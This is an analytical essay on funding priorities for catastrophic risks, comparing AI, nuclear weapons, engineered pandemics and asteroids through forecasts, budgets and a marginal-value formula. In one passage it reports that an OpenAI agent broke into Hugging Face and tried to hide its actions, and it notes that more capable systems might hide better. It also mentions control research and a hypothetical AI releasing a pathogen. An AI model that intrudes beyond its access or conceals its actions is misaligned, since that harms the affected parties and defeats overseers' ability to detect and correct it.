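Some parts of the field are still small, even if the whole no longer is. In the 2025 headcount, only 79 of the 489 people on the non-technical list worked at organisations classed as advocacy groups. On the technical side, about 120 people worked in groups that study what happens inside AI models, while 11 worked in groups that specialise in "control", which means keeping a system from doing damage even if it is trying to. The technical figures exaggerate the contrast, because the analyst put each organisation in only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's people count towards the 120.

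Political work on AI risk is short of money partly because American charities may not support candidates and can lobby only within limits, so a rich foundation can't simply move its grants from research to campaigns. Opponents of strict rules don't have this problem. Leading the Future, a political group backed by investors and by OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, about as much as the whole AI safety field spent in 2023. Funders whose wealth is in AI shares may also hesitate to pay for campaigns that would make those shares less valuable.

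Founders Pledge made two grants on AI risk in the first half of 2026, totalling about $400,000. One funds polling and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, whose political support has weakened. The other funds a group that helps about 130 organisations coordinate their responses to new developments. This grant was made because dozens of those organisations had separately studied the release of one new model and sometimes contradicted one another in public.

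A hundred more advocates could provoke as much opposition as support. But political work passes the test for neglect, because it is short of money for reasons unrelated to whether it would succeed. Not every small area of technical research passes, since some may be short of staff only because researchers tried an approach and found it unpromising.

### What money can't buy

By one forecast, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, roughly twice as many as the field employed in 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for. If the field grows by 40% a year, it will add about 440 jobs, one for every five people who finish a fellowship. Some fellows already have jobs or go on to a doctorate, but a shortage of applicants isn't the main difficulty.

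People who can supervise newcomers or run an organisation are probably scarcer than newcomers. Money therefore helps most where a well-run group has to turn good candidates away. Where no such group exists, a large grant may arrive before anyone can use it well.

A shortage of ideas may limit progress even more. Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation largely alone, whereas about 400,000 people worked on the American programme to land on the Moon. If making AI safe is like the Moon landing, 2,000 people is far too few. If it depends on an insight that nobody has had, the ten-thousandth researcher may add little, although more people trying different approaches would still raise the odds of finding it. Making AI safe probably requires both a large workforce and new insights. Testing models takes many people, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the behaviour of a system more capable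 than its makers.

Outside assessors are also limited by their access to AI companies, which bigger budgets wouldn't increase. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its safety work from within. ITPro reports that the four groups can see unreleased models, source code and training data, as each assessment requires. But their tasks are narrow, and a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

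The value of current and future funding depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. If they are twenty years away, a donor can reasonably train students and wait for the money from the share sales. If they are three years away, most of that money could arrive too late to matter, and a grant today is worth far more than the same grant in 2029. A donor who is unsure should give some extra weight to the early years, partly because groups that grow now will be able to use the later money.

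### When the funders own the companies

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI sees this as an advantage, because the charity can give more as the company succeeds. So far its capacity to give has grown, as investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November.

Asset values can fall as quickly as they rise, and this has cut AI safety funding before. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on a cryptocurrency fortune, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in roughly six months. The FTX exchange went bankrupt that November, and many who had received money after early August had to return it. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position. Even if OpenAI lost 85% of its value, the stake reported in the foundation's tax filing would still cover its $25 billion pledge on paper. But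 the foundation can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company, and selling many at once would lower the price.

Safety funding that depends on investors' faith in AI is poorly matched to the need for it. If investors lose faith, companies will probably build new systems more slowly, so the need for safety work would grow more slowly as the funding shrank. But existing models would remain in use, companies short of cash might cut their safety teams first, and a research group that has dismissed its staff can't reassemble them when prices recover.

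Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem than crashes. If a law halved OpenAI's value, a funder with $167 billion in the company could lose more than it plans to give away in total. Even if the funder never interferes with research, groups that hope for its next grant may avoid certain subjects. Stan makes the related point that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on how highly investors value the companies under scrutiny. Money from governments and from donors without AI shares is therefore worth more than its proportion of the total suggests, especially for political work and for investigating accidents.

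### The five tests

AI risk does badly on every test of whether a problem is solved. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but people know only roughly why. Today's systems still have limits, companies train them to refuse dangerous requests, and few people have tried hard to misuse them. Nobody can say how much each of these has helped, and those limits are disappearing.

Each new model needs new safeguards and tests, so if this work stopped, the next model would be largely unchecked. Measles control also depends on continued vaccination, but the danger from AI is changing as well.

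Researchers can measure what a model can do, but they can't turn those results into a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Many of the measurements come from the companies, which profit from reassuring results. The embedded assessors are meant to reduce that problem, but OpenAI still decides what they may see.

People might notice an AI failure too late. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide its actions, according to The Straits Times. Investigators still discovered them, but a more capable system would presumably hide better, and a lack of reported incidents would then not show that AI is safe.

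Recovery would depend on what had failed. A company can switch off a model on its own computers if it still controls them, but it can't recall one that the public has downloaded. Institutions are also slow to replace. Founders Pledge expects that rebuilding Britain's testing institute would cost far more than defending it now, and the specialists who left would probably have found other jobs by then.

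## How do the four risks compare in one calculation?

A donor with an extra $10 million a year could spend it on asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics or AI. If returns are logarithmic, each extra dollar reduces a risk by p × t/(R ln 2), where p is the chance of the catastrophe, R is current yearly spending, and t is the share of the risk that doubling the spending would remove. Budgets give a rough value for R. The value of p is mostly a matter of judgement, except for asteroids, and t is close to a guess for all four. The calculation is still useful because some of the differences between the risks are so large that the guesses hardly matter.

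### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known estimates are Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, with AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30) as the largest dangers. He put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. These are one philosopher's overall judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

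The Forecasting Research Institute collected a wider range of views in a tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 specialists. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so participants also earned credit for predicting each other's forecasts.

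Rose Hadshar and Bridget Williams, who each wrote up part of the results with the institute, set the forecasts of extinction by 2100 beside Ord's figures:

| Risk | Superforecasters (median) | Specialists in that risk (median) | Ord (existential catastrophe by 2120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Asteroids and comets | Below 0.0043% | Not asked separately | 0.0001% |

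The 0.0043% covers all natural dangers except disease, so it is only an upper limit on the risk from asteroids. Ord's figures also include disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so they are somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone would be.

The two groups disagreed less about mass death than about extinction. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and nuclear specialists gave 8%. For an AI catastrophe, superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI specialists 12%. The institute suggests that the groups differed over nuclear extinction mainly because they disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

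Some of the specialist groups were tiny, and the 1.01% for pathogens comes from only seven people. Williams also warns that the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so these specialists were probably more worried than most people in their fields.

### Which forecasters to believe

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

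Their record so far doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the century would be.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and specialists gave 24.6%. That is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they did, though faster progress isn't necessarily more dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070.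 So even if they changed their minds a lot about timing, their estimate would still be lower than the specialists'.

More recent figures fall inside the same range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The paper also reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, where the typical answer was around 50%, which shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

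### What RAND declined to estimate

The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate how often a catastrophe recurs where there is a natural record of past events. They estimate that an asteroid about 3 km wide, large enough for global devastation, hits roughly every 10 million years. They report published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They give no probability for an AI catastrophe and say there is little evidence for judging the risk of an engineered pandemic.

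They described how each disaster could unfold, what it would do, where someone could interrupt it, and how good the evidence is, rather than centring the assessment on probabilities. They chose this approach because the evidence for many of these risks is so thin that they would have low confidence in any estimate, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

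This approach suits an emergency agency, which needs to know where to intervene, but it doesn't help much with dividing money. Anyone who budgets $300 million for asteroids and $500 million for AI has already judged how the two compare, and writing down the probabilities lets others see and criticise that judgement.

### Mass death

The calculation below uses the tournament's figures for nuclear weapons and AI. For asteroids, the high figure is a remaining risk of 1 in 50,000 per century, which applies if every impact by an object over 1 km kills a tenth of humanity. The low figure is 1 in 160,000, which applies if only one such impact in ten is that deadly.

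| Risk | Low p | High p | Yearly spending (R) | Share removed by doubling (t, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km | 0.00006% | 0.002% | $300 million | 10–50% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | $3 billion | 1–5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.8% | 3% (assumed) | $1 billion (assumed) | 1–10% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | $500 million (assumed) | 1–10% |

The 3% for engineered pandemics is a guess, but it fits Williams's finding that every group in the tournament thought a biological catastrophe was less likely than a nuclear or AI one. The $1 billion is a little above the American prevention-equivalent figure of $810 million, to allow for spending by other countries. The AI figure is a guess at 2026 spending, because the last reasonably complete count was $120 million for 2023.

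Asteroids get the highest t because another decade of searching could find more than half of the large ones still undiscovered, although a discovery helps only if someone can deflect the object. Nuclear weapons get a lower maximum t than AI because much of the danger depends on a few governments, which outsiders can hardly influence. Someone who disagrees can scale the results, since doubling t doubles the answer.

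The next table shows how much spending an extra $10 million a year until 2100 would reduce each risk, in chances per million. The lowest figure uses the low values of p and t, and the highest uses the high values. The middle figure is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest.

| Risk | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9 | 6.1 | 19 |
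| Engineered pandemics | 1.2 | 7.1 | 43 |
| AI | 6.1 | 46 | 350 |

Asteroids come last in every combination because their highest figure is below the lowest figure for any other risk. AI comes first in the middle column, but if doubling AI safety spending removes only 1% of the risk and the superforecasters are right about p, an extra dollar does more good on nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics at their highest figures. Those two risks are too close to rank against each other.

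The result for asteroids depends on counting the whole $300 million, most of which pays for finding smaller objects. If only $30 million is spent on the large ones, the asteroid figures rise tenfold and the highest becomes 4.8, above the lowest figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics. But that comparison uses the most favourable assumption at every step. If Willis and colleagues are right that global devastation requires an object of about 3 km, even the low asteroid probability may be too high.

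### Extinction

The low extinction probabilities for the three human-made risks come from the superforecasters. The high ones come from Ord for AI and engineered pandemics, and from the specialists for nuclear weapons. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a range for asteroids and comets of 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million per year, or 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million per century. Spending and t are unchanged, and the last three columns again give chances in a million.

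| Risk | Low p | High p | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3.3% | 0.01 | 0.8 | 48 |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 1.1 | 18 | 290 |

AI's lead over nuclear weapons is much larger here, about 80 times in the middle column instead of eight. This is because forecasters can easily imagine a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity, but struggle to imagine one killing everybody when people live in places as remote as Pacific islands. The order could reverse only if nearly every assumption favoured nuclear weapons.

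The estimate for engineered pandemics is the least certain of the four. Ord's probability is 330 times the superforecasters', so this risk could rank close to AI or, at the bottom of its range, slightly below asteroids. A donor who cares mainly about extinction would gain more from a better estimate of this probability than of the asteroid probability, because the whole asteroid range is too low to matter.

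### What decides the order

Dividing the middle figures for mass death into their parts shows what puts AI ahead of each of the others:

| AI compared with | Probability | Tractability | Neglectedness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km | × 14,000 | ÷ 7 | ÷ 1.7 | × 1,200 |
| Nuclear weapons | × 0.9 | × 1.4 | × 6 | × 8 |
| Engineered pandemics | × 3.3 | × 1 | × 2 | × 6.5 |

Asteroids rank low in this comparison only because a catastrophic impact is so unlikely. They are easier to deal with than AI and now receive less money, so a donor who looked only at budgets and tractability would choose them. But astronomers have already shown that most of the danger originally feared doesn't exist.

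On these figures, AI and nuclear weapons are about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, and an extra dollar does more good on AI mainly because AI gets a sixth as much money. If AI safety spending rose to $3 billion a year and nothing else changed, an extra dollar would do only about 1.3 times as much good on AI as on nuclear weapons.

AI's lead over nuclear weapons also depends on which nuclear budget goes into the formula. Using the $27 million that private funders spent in 2021, instead of the $3 billion that governments spend, would put nuclear weapons about 15 times ahead of AI. But t, the share of the danger that doubling the budget removes, would also have to fall, because doubling $27 million can hardly remove as much as doubling $3 billion. The two risks would score the same if doubling the private money removed about 0.15% of the danger of a nuclear catastrophe. Nobody knows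 whether it would, so this table gives a donor with a strong nuclear project no reason to drop it.

The tournament participants seem to have reasoned similarly. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. The organisers also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, and in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Starting from zero removes the difference in neglectedness that had favoured AI.

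### Earlier comparisons

Jason Matheny, who later became RAND's president, made an early calculation of this kind in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). He supposed that spending $20 billion on detecting and deflecting asteroids could halve a 1 in a million chance of extinction this century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, the spending would save 8 billion expected life-years at $2.50 each.

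Matheny's figure, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's costs for biosecurity, is low mainly because it counts people in the very distant future, so it is consistent with asteroids ranking last. Spending the same $20 billion to cut a 0.38% risk from AI by 1% would save 76 times as many life-years. Matheny's figure shows that work on asteroids is worth doing if future people count fully, but it doesn't show which risk should come first.

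Open Philanthropy scored a longer list of catastrophic risks in about 2015, mostly by informal judgement. It put near-Earth asteroids in the lowest of its five priority groups and noted that others were already tracking the largest ones. Engineered and natural pandemics came first, and AI was in the second group. Open Philanthropy's staff rated the danger from AI as high, but a large donor had just entered the field and they weren't sure how much room was left for other funders. They rated nuclear weapons as a fairly high risk with few good openings for a philanthropist.

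So its scoring agrees with the calculation's result for asteroids but differs for AI, and that difference has more to do with money than danger. The agreement is only modest support, because many people who make such estimates read one another's work.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, compared two projects instead of whole fields. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. Storing a year's food for seven billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, but would help after a nuclear war or a comet impact as well. These are the average reductions in the yearly chance of a global catastrophe for each dollar spent:

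| Dangers included | Asteroid tracking and redirection | Food stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets only | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Nuclear war as well | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Asteroid work is 20 times better value than food stockpiles if the calculation leaves out nuclear war. Including nuclear war makes food stockpiles 2.5 times better value, although they cost 240 times as much. Barrett's inputs are illustrative, and his asteroid risk of about 1 in 17,000 per century is roughly four times the more recent estimate of 1 in 72,000. Using the newer estimate would increase the advantage of food stockpiles to about ten times.

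He then asked how much it would be worth paying to remove all uncertainty about the risks and the projects before choosing. The answer was about $400 million with nuclear war excluded and $2 billion with it included. Research is worth more when nuclear war is included because that risk is larger and less certain, so learning its true size is more likely to change the decision. These figures are upper limits, since real research never removes all uncertainty. Still, they are a good argument for studying questions such as nuclear winter, which accounts for much of the disagreement about extinction.

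### Are the probabilities too soft to multiply?

Critics can say that multiplying one guess by another only produces a worse guess that looks more exact. Some participants in the tournament also put the risk of extinction at exactly zero: 10 out of 161 for nuclear war and 7 out of 163 for AI, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. For anyone who really believes the risk is zero, no budget could make the work worthwhile.

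The objection holds for close comparisons. On these figures an extra dollar does 1.2 times as much good against engineered pandemics as against nuclear weapons, but that difference is meaningless when each figure could be wrong by a factor of five or ten. The objection is much weaker when the difference is a factor of 1,200, as it is between AI and asteroids in the middle column. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 24,000 for the two to be equal. A sceptic can believe it is that low, but would have to be very confident about a technology that has repeatedly surprised forecasters.

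A donor who is unsure about a probability should average the plausible estimates rather than assume a low one. If the donor thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and Ord's 10% are equally likely to be right about AI extinction, the average is 5.2%. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, even though the donor gives it only a 50% chance of being right. A few alarmed experts can therefore have a large effect on the result, so it matters whether their reasons are good.

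The values of t are more doubtful than the probabilities. Hundreds of people have spent months estimating p, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate t for a whole field with comparable care. When a donor has evidence about a particular project, the best remedy is to use that evidence instead of t.

### Risks that affect one another

The table lists each risk separately, but AI could help someone engineer a pathogen, and a pandemic could make a war more likely. Williams suggests that some specialists may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen when they estimated the risk of a pandemic. If so, adding the rows would count the same deaths under both AI and pandemics and overstate the total. A donor can avoid part of this problem by judging a project on its effect on all the risks. For instance, screening DNA orders reduces the danger from terrorists and from an AI system that needs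 a laboratory to make something for it.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck raised a different problem in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Even if preventing each catastrophe is worth more than it costs, a society shouldn't necessarily prevent them all, and judging them one at a time can lead to bad choices. Suppose that ten projects would each cost 10% of a country's income, and that each would be worth 15% of it if the country did nothing else. Paying for all ten would leave people with nothing to live on. Each further loss of income hurts more than the last, so the value of one project depends on which others the country pays for.

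This is a serious point about projects the size of a world food stockpile, which Barrett priced at $1.8 trillion. It hardly affects a choice about $10 million, or even about doubling all the budgets in the table, which total less than $5 billion, because at that scale nobody has to give up one kind of protection to pay for another.

### One donor and a government

An extra $10 million is 2% of the assumed AI budget, so a donor giving that much can put it all into the top-ranked risk. A foundation with billions has to recalculate as it spends. With these middle figures, once AI safety spending reached about $3.3 billion a year, the next dollar would do as much good against engineered pandemics, and at about $3.8 billion, as much against nuclear weapons. Such a foundation should spread its money over all three risks.

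Governments have a further reason not to follow the ranking, because they can fund every programme whose benefits exceed its cost. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even if a government counts only the lives of its present citizens. They think such analysis is a better basis for democratic policy than asking voters to make large sacrifices for people in the distant future.

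Large asteroids show how the test works for a low-ranked risk. If an impact killed a tenth of the roughly 340 million Americans, the loss would be $340 trillion at $10 million a life. If the chance of such an impact is 1 in 72,000 per century, removing the danger would be worth about $47 million a year to the United States alone. If an average impact killed only 1% of Americans, removing the danger would be worth about $5 million a year. Either sum could pay for continuing to search for large objects with existing telescopes, but not for a telescope that costs more than a billion dollars. That telescope has to be justified mainly by the smaller asteroids it will find.

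The same test gives a much larger figure for AI, even with the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of mass death. A programme that reduced this risk by a hundredth would prevent about 7,000 expected American deaths by 2100, which is worth roughly $1 billion a year. The United States could afford both this programme and the asteroid search, and closing the search because asteroids came last would save very little.

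Governments can also do things that no donor can buy, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, giving inspectors access to AI companies, or agreeing with a rival to keep fewer missiles ready to launch. The formula measures what an extra dollar achieves, so it gives these actions almost no weight, although they may reduce the risk more than any budget in the table.
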